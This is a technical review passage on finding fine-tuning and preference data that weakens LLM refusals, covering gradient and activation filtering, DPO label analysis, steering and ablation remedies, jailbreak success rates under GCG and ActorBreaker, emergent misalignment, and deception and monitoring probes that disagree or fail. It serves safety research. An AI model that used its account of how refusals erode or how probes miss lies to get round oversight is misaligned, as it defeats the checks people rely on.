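SimpleLoRIF, from Reddy and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for gradient directions enough to use them on a full instruction dataset. It keeps LoRIF's compressed gradients but drops the curvature correction and computes gradients only in the last four layers. Reddy and colleagues chose four layers by testing how well gradients predicted which maths questions a model would newly learn to answer. Four layers gave an area under the curve of 0.684, compared with 0.65 for two, and using six or eight added little. Safety-relevant changes might be concentrated in other layers, since LARF and DataShield both found the strongest signals near the middle of the network.

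They applied the method to Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 examples. Computing the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, SafeRLHF, and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that matched most closely. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

The trained models were tested with GCG, an attack that searches for tokens that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

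| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by a judge | Fifth removed by two-sided gradients | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and refers to Qwen, where the success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative reduction is 40%, or 4.7 points, but removing random data already lowered the rate by 2 points. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. Its success rates fell by 3 to 7 points but stayed between 36% and 43%.

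The comparison with the judge is less informative than it looks. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, graded every example from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random to remove exactly 20% of the collection. The judge filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths, code and tables. This is probably because the judge had given a bad grade to only about 5% of the whole collection, so the rest of the removals were close to random.

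A test on Llama 3.2 1B with different cut-offs supports this reading. When Reddy and colleagues removed 5% or 10% of the data, the gradient filter was only 1.3 points better than the judge, which is within the margin of error. The judge did best at 10%, with a success rate of 35%, while the gradient filter kept improving up to 20%, where the rate was 30.3%. At 40% the rate rose to 39%, slightly above the 38% for the full dataset. So gradients found damaging examples that the judge missed, but removing too much data cancelled the benefit.

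SafeTulu's score compares examples only with unsafe responses. This one-sided approach failed for He and colleagues, but here it surprisingly did better than the two-sided score on all four models. The filter also removed 39.4% of the WildJailbreak part of Tulu 3, which includes refusals of harmful requests. It removed a plain one-sentence refusal but kept a longer one that suggests a legal alternative. As in the DATE-LM benchmark, gradient scores do not seem to distinguish harmful answers from refusals on the same topic, but the filter removed enough damaging data elsewhere to make up for this. A version that protected the refusals might do better.

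### From insecure code to harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers of an emergently misaligned model. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. From each of two models trained on the insecure code, they collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

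For Mistral Small 24B, the insecure examples usually scored higher, with an area under the curve of 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the area was 0.604. With gradients from the original models, before any training on insecure code, the areas fell to 0.431 and 0.552, respectively. The scores would therefore have been almost no help to a developer who wanted to screen the code before training.

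Even the 0.865 may overstate the connection. The fine-tuned model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and it generated the harmful answers itself. It therefore assigns high probability to both the insecure code and the harmful answers, which alone could make their gradients more similar. A fairer test would include code that the model had trained on without becoming misaligned.

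### Whether the methods agree

The papers compare these methods by the damage their chosen examples cause, not by how much their selections overlap. But the kinds of examples each method chooses suggest that the overlap is often small. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest for Llama 3.1 were about two and a half times as long as usual, and 872 of them were point-by-point answers, compared with 276 in an average 1,000. DataShield's top-ranked Dolly examples were also long, and many were brainstorming tasks or open-ended questions. Its lowest-ranked examples were mostly classification tasks and questions about a given passage.

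Gradient methods often choose shorter examples. When He and colleagues used hate speech as their reference, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were maths or unit conversion, and some of the answers were a single number. In six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3, the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. A filter based on gradient size may choose short examples even more often, since short responses tend to have larger gradients.

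The choice of layer also affects which examples are selected. Li and colleagues compared LARF's top 1,000 examples from different layers and found that their chosen layer shared relatively few with the others. Methods with similar results may therefore be finding different parts of a large pool of damaging data. If so, combining two methods could remove more of that data, though it would also remove more useful examples.

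The rankings transfer between models better than this disagreement might suggest. He et al. selected examples using Llama 2 7B's activations, but fine-tuning on the top 100 also raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers to 57%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. SafeTulu used scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and still helped an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

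The evidence that SEAL's weights transfer between models is weaker. Shen and colleagues trained the weights on Pythia 2.8B and used them to choose data for Merlinite 7B. When they kept 80% of the data, SEAL raised the safety win rate by 15.7%, compared with 5% for random selection. When they kept only 20%, SEAL raised it by 14.5%, slightly less than the 15.2% for random selection.

Even when a ranking transfers between models, the examples it selects can damage some models more than others. Llama Guard ranks Dolly the same way whichever model will be trained on it, so Zhang and colleagues in effect gave three models the same 1,000 examples. The rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 rose to 82.5% for Llama 3 and 80% for Qwen 2.5, but only to 40.8% for Llama 3.1.

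Transfer was least reliable for emergent misalignment. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the area under the curve fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so the secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code. In the opposite direction, the area fell only from 0.865 to 0.832. They suggest that the link between insecure code and general malice is less direct than a general loss of safety, and so depends more on the model.

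### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without removing its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They built a second direction, this one for harmfulness, from the activations at the end of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, it was almost perpendicular to the compliance direction. Training on benign data moved the model's activations on harmful prompts only slightly along the harmfulness direction but much further towards compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained easy to separate.

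This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Distances along different directions are not on the same scale, so a small movement along one could matter as much as a large movement along another. Even if harmful prompts can be separated from harmless ones in the activations, the model may no longer use the distinction. A stronger test would push the fine-tuned model back along the compliance direction and check whether its refusals returned.

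He and colleagues have better evidence for a narrower explanation because they changed the data and measured the result. They took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the responses as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the beginning. The rate of harmful answers after training rose from 13% to 55.5%, although the content was nearly the same. Training on 100 examples that were already lists gave a rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 maths examples gave 56.3%.

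They suspect that the first few words are responsible. A refusal usually starts with something like "I'm sorry", and a model that has learned to start with "1." skips that step. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that when models trained on DataShield's riskiest examples answered harmful prompts, their predictions differed most from the original model's at the beginning of the answer. The two explanations are compatible, since a habit of answering immediately is one form of compliance.

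This could also explain why both long lists and one-number answers appear among the damaging examples. Li and colleagues think that long, detailed responses disrupt the short replies a model normally gives to harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues suspect that direct answers cause the damage, because their filter removed more simple coding tasks and kept more algebra and calculus problems. If both long and short answers can weaken refusals, length alone probably isn't the cause.

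Reddy and colleagues also suggest failed tool use as a source of damage. In NuminaMath, a part of Tulu 3 where the model solves problems by running Python code, their filter removed about 13.5% of the examples with error messages. That is 1.71 times the average for NuminaMath (7.9%), but less than the 20% the filter removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. Failed tool use may be worse than successful tool use, but these numbers are not evidence that it is worse than ordinary data. The researchers call the patterns suggestive. They could test this one by removing only the examples with errors and training again.

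### What filtering costs and how far it helps

A filter that removes useful examples could make a model less capable, and one that removes too many helpful answers could make it refuse harmless requests. So far, the loss of capability has been small. Li and colleagues used LARF to remove a fifth of the data from code, medical and maths datasets, then compared three models trained on the remaining data with versions trained after removing a random fifth instead. No score on the target task was more than half a point lower with LARF. With SafeTulu, none of the four models' average scores on six tests of ability fell by more than one point.

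Few of the papers measure over-refusal. Reddy and colleagues did, and found that SafeTulu changed the share of harmless requests that models refused by between −3.8 and +1.6 points, mostly within the margin of error. But these models already refused at least half of the requests in that test. Neither the LARF nor the DataShield paper reports over-refusal after training, so one of the most striking results is hard to interpret. Training Llama 3.1 on LARF's lowest-ranked 1,000 Alpaca examples cut its rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 13.3% to 0.3%. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just refuse more requests in general.

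The safety gains also depend on the dataset. Compared with random removal, filtering in LARF's tests on specialised data lowered the rate of harmful answers by 4 to 6 points for code but by less than a point for maths. On medical questions, it lowered the rate by 6 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and by less than a point for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

There may be a limit to what any ranking can achieve. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models trained on the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety were safer than models trained on 100 random examples, but more than 52% of attacks still succeeded in every setting. The paper concludes that conflicting gradients make the damage worse, but that the general drift from fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals without them. For such models, a filter can choose less damaging data but cannot make the training safe. Li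 and colleagues expect filtering to protect models better when combined with training methods designed to preserve safety.

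## What a preference pair teaches

A supervised example gives the model one response to learn, but DPO trains it on the contrast between the two responses in a preference pair. A mildly rude accepted response can weaken refusals if the rejected response is a refusal, and even a harmful one may do little damage if the rejected response is just as harmful. Researchers therefore score a pair by how its two responses differ.

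### Why the score is a difference

The DPO loss depends on the model through a single number, Δ, which measures how much the accepted response has gained on the rejected one since training began. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\nabla\log p(y^{+}\mid x;\theta')-\nabla\log p(y^{-}\mid x;\theta')\right]$$

When training starts, Δ is zero for every pair and the factor in front of the bracket is −β/2, so pairs differ only in the bracket. Anything both responses would teach equally, such as the language they are written in, cancels out. As training continues, the factor shrinks toward zero for pairs the model has already learned.

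Activation scores copy the form of the bracket. With h as the average activation over a response's tokens, the vector for a pair is

$$d=h(x,y^{+})-h(x,y^{-})$$

and its score is how far d points along some direction of interest. Suppose the direction measures compliance. In one pair, the accepted response has a projection of 4.0 and the rejected response 3.9, because both comply with the request. In another, the accepted response has a projection of 3.0 and the rejected response, a refusal, has −1.0. Judged by the accepted response alone, the first pair looks worse. The differences are 0.1 and 4.0, so the second pair teaches far more compliance. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its score.

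This is the projection difference with the rejected response in place of the model's own answer, and that substitution can make its predictions wrong. *Where do LLM values come from* describes training OLMo 3 7B with DPO on the HH-Harmless preference pairs. The accepted responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the difference predicted a safer model, but the model became less safe. The paper's explanation is that even the accepted responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself.

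### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

The two most detailed studies of preference data come from Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of work. In Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 7B, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". The increase was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

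To describe this change as a vector, Xiao and Aranguri used the 150 prompts on which the model gave harmful answers only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. They ran the old and new answers through the model from before DPO and averaged the differences:

$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[h(x_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-h(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\right]$$

They call b a probe, although it is a difference of averages and not a trained classifier. When they added b to the earlier model's activations at layer 20, the model gave harmful answers more often to requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly more often to requests without one. So the vector seems to capture this particular behaviour.

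They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity between d and b. The highest-ranked pairs had similarities of almost 0.6. In most of them, the prompt was for a crude or sexual story, with detailed instructions about tone, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. Another prompt was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. At the bottom of the ranking, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied. In one of these pairs, the accepted response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show, which looks more like over-refusal than safety. Because cosine similarity ignores magnitude, a pair whose responses differ slightly can rank as high as one whose responses differ starkly.

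To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, repeated the DPO training and gave each new model 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small loss |
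| Drop every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many of these pairs were mislabeled. That is plausible for the top of the ranking. The responses came from twenty language models, and GPT-4o graded them and picked the best as the accepted one. A grader that rewards following instructions could easily prefer a harmful answer of the right length to a refusal. But swapping would reduce harmful answers even if the original labels were defensible, because each swapped pair teaches the model to refuse. Maths performance fell further as more pairs were swapped. Further down the ranking, swapping probably taught the model to prefer worse answers to ordinary questions.

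The 84% also needs context. Xiao and Aranguri looked for source models whose accepted responses appeared unusually often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They tried four rankings, which produced four different sets of models. The best set came from a ranking that compared each pair with all 150 difference vectors and kept the highest similarity, instead of using the average vector b. Dropping models also removes much more data than dropping 30,000 pairs. If all twenty models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, while 30,000 pairs are only 8%.

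Ranking the pairs with b cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS adapted to DPO and $500 for GPT-5-mini as a judge. Grading the 3.2 million sampled answers used to derive b would have added roughly $2,000 at the judge's price per response.

LESS and the judge did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed the fewest pairs, perhaps because the most damaging few thousand are easy to recognise from their text. A developer who can spare only a little data may therefore do better with the judge. Over-refusal also rose slightly after both dropping and swapping pairs, as one would expect if some of those pairs had taught the model to answer harmless but edgy requests.

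### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Xiao and Aranguri found one group of training pairs that favoured complying with harmful requests and another that favoured refusing them. The model learned to comply, and a ranking of the pairs doesn't explain why. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that every behaviour has a most influential training example, and that finding it does not show why the opposing examples failed to cancel its effect. To explain that, a developer needs to estimate the net effect of the whole dataset.

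Goodfire's other study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tries to make this estimate before training. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training that rewards a model but penalises it for moving far from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model's probability for a response and r is the reward, the best possible model gives the response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

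The right-hand side treats the reward as a product of scores c, one for each concept that the preference labels favour. Suppose β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely. One scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for bold formatting, while the other scores 0.4 and 0.3. After training, the first answer is 2 × 3 = 6 times as likely as the second. If the developer never meant to reward bold text, the factor of 3 is a side effect, and removing it leaves a ratio of 2. The calculation assumes that the concepts vary independently, which is often false.

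To find out which concepts a dataset favours, they used SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the OLMo 3 models. The main version of the method has three steps:

- Sort the features into groups that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups.
- Sort the pairs into 512 clusters by which features appear in either response, ignoring which response is the accepted one. A cluster might contain all the pairs about weapons, whether the accepted response helps or refuses.
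- For each cluster and feature group, count the features that are active only in the accepted response, subtract those active only in the rejected response, and divide by the size of the group. Then compare the cluster's average with the average for all other pairs.

Suppose a group has ten features, with four active only in the accepted response and one active only in the rejected response. The pair scores (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If pairs inside a cluster average 0.3 and pairs outside it average 0.05, the effect is 0.25. The comparison with outside pairs matters because accepted responses may be longer, which would make many features more active in them across all clusters. Bhalla and colleagues also split the data in half and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves.

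A second version of the method first groups prompts with similar features, then looks for group-specific differences between accepted and rejected responses. It can therefore find narrow habits that an average over the whole dataset would hide.

Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much more or less active each group of SAE features had become. The main version of the method predicted these changes from the preference pairs with an R² of 0.9, meaning that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes. The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58, partly because many of its groups cover only about 0.1% of the data.

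Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that introduces the method alongside the company's product, Silico, cites an R² of 0.9 as evidence that one can accurately predict which behaviours training will amplify. The result is impressive, but the test was narrow. It covered one model, with prompts from the training dataset itself, and a few large shifts in style could account for much of the fit. The result doesn't show that the method can predict how often a model will help with a harmful request it has never seen.

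Some evidence from outside Goodfire supports this. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) predicted how DPO would change the values that OLMo 3 7B expresses, using only the differences between activations for accepted and rejected responses. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. However, most of the change came from the model refusing less, so the method may have detected little more than the drop in refusals.

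The broader study, *Where do LLM values come from*, found mostly positive but uneven correlations across several models and datasets, and it describes the overall results in its opening summary as somewhat inconclusive. It also tested swapping the chosen and rejected labels on 16,000 of OLMo's preference pairs. Training on the swapped pairs moved the model's values mostly towards refusal, and changed them more than training on the original pairs did. Swapping the labels doesn't change the size of the differences between responses, so their effect must also depend on what the model has already learned.

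### How Dolci weakened safety

The analysis of Dolci revealed many pairs in which the accepted response complied with an unsafe request. Some of these requests used fiction as a cover. For example, one prompt sets up a lawless world called Cyberia and then asks how to find a drug dealer there. DPO on Dolci made models more likely to answer harmful requests, as did DPO on the similar Tulu 3 preference data. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci and OLMo, says that Goodfire traced part of this regression to such pairs.

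Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept.

**Filtering** drops pairs, or single words within them, when the unwanted concept seems to explain the preference. The safety filter used a direction built from harmful and harmless prompts to score how strongly each response pointed towards refusal. It then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response's score exceeded the accepted response's by the most.

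In **inoculation prompting**, the training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and that instruction is left out when people use the model. If a prompt already asks for flattery, the model can produce the flattering response without becoming more flattering in general.

**Steering during training** adds a direction to the model's activations while it trains. If that direction already makes the unwanted trait likely, producing the trait requires less change to the weights.

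**Reward shaping** puts the concept scores directly into the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta+\lambda\,(s^{+}-s^{-})\right)$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the accepted and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength. Suppose λ is −2 and the accepted response complies while the rejected one refuses, so s⁺ − s⁻ is −1. The added term is then +2, and the pair's initial pull on the weights falls from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.12. If the accepted response is the refusal, the added term is −2 and the pull rises to 0.88. Reward shaping therefore reweights the pairs without removing any, and in this example it weakens those that teach compliance and strengthens those that teach refusal.

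For each model, the table gives the percentage of harmful answers on a set of safety tests and, after the slash, the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. Llama 3.1 8B and the OLMo models were trained on Dolci, and the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the Tulu 3 pairs.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
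| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which reduced harmful answers the most in every model. But three of the four models then answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering looks better on balance. It reduced harmful answers to their level before DPO or lower, and every filtered model answered more harmless requests than before DPO. Both methods kept the models' average scores on ability tests within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. The table shows the best setting for each method, which somewhat overstates how well they all work,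 especially for the two smallest models, where the researchers tried the most settings.

Steering was less reliable. In the version shown in the table, the researchers steered against refusal while the model learned from accepted responses, hoping it would compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. Instead, the training seems to have weakened the refusal direction, since adding it to the trained model's activations had less effect than before. Steering on the rejected responses, to account for why the labels disfavoured refusals, cut the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful answers to 8.8%. Inoculation prompts did not consistently improve safety, and Bhalla and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

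### Where filtering and the other remedies fell short

The remedies worked best when a concept was easy to separate from everything else. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the training data to teach Llama 3.1 8B an artificial trait, such as a cheerful tone, overconfidence or constantly mentioning goblins. The goblin version mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to test questions. Inoculation prompts, steering and reward shaping all reduced the artificial traits substantially. Filtering single words was less reliable for traits like cheerfulness, which come through in a whole response, than for the goblin trait, which consists of particular words. The experiment doesn't count against filtering whole examples, because removing all the rewritten pairs would trivially have solved the problem.

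Formatting habits are an example of entangled concepts. Training on Dolci makes models use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Filtering words and reward shaping brought these habits closest to their level before DPO. But targeting just one of the five usually reduced the others too, because many of the probes detected elaborate style in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less. A developer who targets one habit should therefore check related ones.

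Four narrower problems were harder to fix:

- praising users who propose nonsensical physics theories
- writing fan fiction on questionable themes
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them made up

DPO on Dolci made all four problems worse. The best remedy for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable, and even made-up links remained more common than before DPO.

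In some of the fan fiction, characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Few people would think to test for this, which shows why it helps to search the data without deciding in advance what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out fan-fiction pairs by searching for telltale phrases, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised data from the previous stage of training. DPO may have amplified a tendency the model already had, and removing preference pairs can't undo earlier training.

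Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report a broader failure of filtering in supervised fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Dropping the top 10% of examples was generally no better than dropping a random 10%, whether they ranked the examples with a probe, a language-model judge, activation differences or EK-FAC. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid", but the model still validated feelings as much as before. Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the removed examples to a set of coding problems brought it back.

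Their scoring methods did work on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the full mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, removing those with the highest probe scores lowered it to 2.7%, and removing those the judge selected lowered it to zero. Filtering worked here because the misaligned answers came from training on a distinct part of the data.

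The other behaviours may not come from any particular part of the data. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them, although it barely affected refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses brings them out. They trained small adapters on 1% of the original dataset, so a full training run might give a different result. But if they are right, a better score would not help, because no small group of examples is responsible. Their explanation would also account for why filtering works well for refusals, which depend more on particular examples.

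### Methods that leave the data alone

When dropping examples doesn't work, or when the developer needs them for another reason, it may be better to change how the model learns from them. One option is concept ablation fine-tuning, from kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It removes unwanted directions from the activations throughout training. For a single direction v of length 1, each activation h becomes

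$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. The model can't use the concept to fit the training data, at least not through that direction, and the gradient can't push activations along v. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

They tested this on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They found directions by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, or by looking through SAE features, and picked the ones that responded to crime, violence or secrecy. Removing these directions during retraining reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B, while both models still learned to write insecure code. Stopping the training early did not explain the result, because models trained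 on a smaller amount of insecure code were more misaligned than models retrained without the directions that wrote equally insecure code.

The blocking also has to apply to the activations themselves. Grant and colleagues removed only the gradient along the evil direction, and their model became almost as evil as it did with ordinary training. The two experiments also used different data and different numbers of directions, which could explain the different results instead.

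Preventative steering, which Anthropic introduced along with persona vectors, adds the unwanted direction during training, whereas ablation removes it. A model that is already being pushed towards evil can fit evil responses without changing its weights much, and the push disappears when the developer stops adding the direction. Both methods remove the training pressure to learn the trait, but ablation does so by making the concept unavailable.

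Neither method requires the developer to identify the responsible examples, so both could in principle help with traits that are spread thinly across a dataset. But both methods require the right directions. For one task, kh4dien and colleagues could not separate two related grammatical concepts, and ablation failed. They also warn that a model may find a way around the blocked directions, or learn another unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block. They expect that if a developer can write examples of the behaviour she wants, adding those to the training data will probably work better against emergent misalignment.

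## Disagreement between probes, labels and judges

A probe's score alone doesn't show when the probe is wrong. A curator can look for errors by comparing the score with another source, such as the dataset's existing label, other probes' scores, or a language-model judge's assessment. The meaning of a disagreement depends on which source the probe disagrees with.

### A probe against the label

If a harmfulness probe gives a high score to a response labelled safe, either the label or the probe is wrong. Conflicts like this are used to find label errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which fits a model to the labelled data and uses its predicted probabilities or losses to give each label a trust score. The curator then drops the least trusted examples or has someone relabel them. For this to work, the model must learn the pattern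 in the correct labels without also learning the mistakes, so it is safer to check each example with a probe that wasn't trained on it.

When an inaccurate probe disagrees with a label, the probe is usually the one that is wrong. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a probe judges 80% of examples correctly whatever their labels. It contradicts 400 of the 500 wrong labels, but also 1,900 of the 9,500 correct ones. Only 17% of the disagreements are labelling errors, so changing every disputed label would correct 400 labels and make 1,900 wrong. If the probe is right 98% of the time, 72% of the disagreements are labelling errors. Even then, fewer harmful answers after relabelling would not prove that the original labels were wrong, as the label swaps on OLMo 2 showed.

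When a probe or judge disagrees with a label, sometimes neither is wrong. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% between human annotators on HH-RLHF's preference pairs, so many conflicts with those labels are probably differences of taste.

### Several probes against one another

Suppose three probes for the same property give a disputed example scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, and all three give a borderline example 0.65. The mean is 0.65 in both cases, so a rule that drops examples with a mean above some threshold will either drop both or keep both. The standard deviation is 0.32 for the disputed example and zero for the borderline one, so a rule that flags standard deviations above 0.2 flags only the disputed example.

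The two examples also have different problems. Every probe is unsure about the borderline example, which suggests that it is ambiguous. On the disputed example the probes are fairly confident but contradict each other, which suggests that it is unlike the data they learned from. Entropy can separate these cases. For a probability p it is

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is zero when a probe is certain and 0.693 when p is 0.5. For K probes with scores p₁ to p_K and mean p̄, the disagreement is

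$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The entropy of the mean score is 0.647 for both examples. The average entropy of the individual scores is 0.416 for the disputed example and 0.647 for the borderline one. Disagreement is the difference between the two entropies, so it is 0.231 for the disputed example and zero for the borderline one. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) drops comparisons whose average entropy exceeds 0.6. That rule would remove the borderline example and keep the disputed one. It assumes that the scores are reasonable probabilities, but probe scores often aren't.

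Probes can also disagree because they detect different things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each using activations recorded under an honest and a dishonest instruction. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. On one set of lies told under pressure, a generic probe had an area under the curve of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. If only one probe in a committee is specialized in this way, its high score may be correct even when the others score low, and averaging would hide it.

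These results suggest varying the instructions, not only the layer or the training facts, when building a committee of probes. But they measure how well each probe performs, and two equally accurate probes can still make different mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues also propose combining specialised probes.

### Query by committee

Using disagreement to choose data goes back to query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992. It is a form of active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label. The algorithm trains several models on the labels collected so far and selects examples on which they disagree. Some of the models must be wrong about these examples, so labelling them is likely to be more informative than labelling examples on which the models all agree.

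In 1999 Argamon-Engelson and Dagan measured disagreement within a committee of models by the entropy of its votes. The entropy is zero when the models are unanimous and 0.693 when 20 models split evenly between two answers.

Query by committee treats disputed examples as the most valuable, whereas label-error detection treats them as suspect. Both can be right, because query by committee assumes someone can supply a correct label. Training on a disputed example without a better label loses that advantage.

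### A probe against a judge

When a probe flags an example that a judge considers harmless, the disagreement may reflect how this particular model processes the example. The activations contain no extra facts about the example, because the model computes them from the same text that the judge reads. Information about the model's processing matters for safety-degrading examples, because their effect varies between models and, as Reddy and colleagues note, safety judges struggle to detect them.

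The judge's score may also leave out information that the judge represents internally. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), probes on a few dozen features of the judge's activations usually predicted summary quality better than its score did. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found something similar when three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters graded their own maths answers. It compared the probability each model gave to "yes, this is correct" with a probe on the model's activations. If a reviewer could check only the most doubtful 5% of answers, ranking them by the probe would catch between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking them by that probability, with a median of 7.4. Both methods used the same prompt, so the advantage came from reading the model's internal state instead of its verdict.

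However, the probe needed labelled answers from the same kind of task. It was less accurate for every model when the researchers moved it between the two maths datasets, but they also changed the models' numerical precision and the length limit on answers. So when the probe disagrees with the judge on unfamiliar data, the probe may be wrong.

Combining a probe with a judge can improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to find conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences. They sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language-model classifier and averaged the two scores. This generally outperformed either method alone for the same amount of computation, even with some classifiers that were weaker than the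 probe. The system was designed for monitoring, but a curator could use it to choose which training examples to send to a judge. It would not correct the probe's errors on examples scored far from the median, because those never reach the judge.

### What to do with disputed examples

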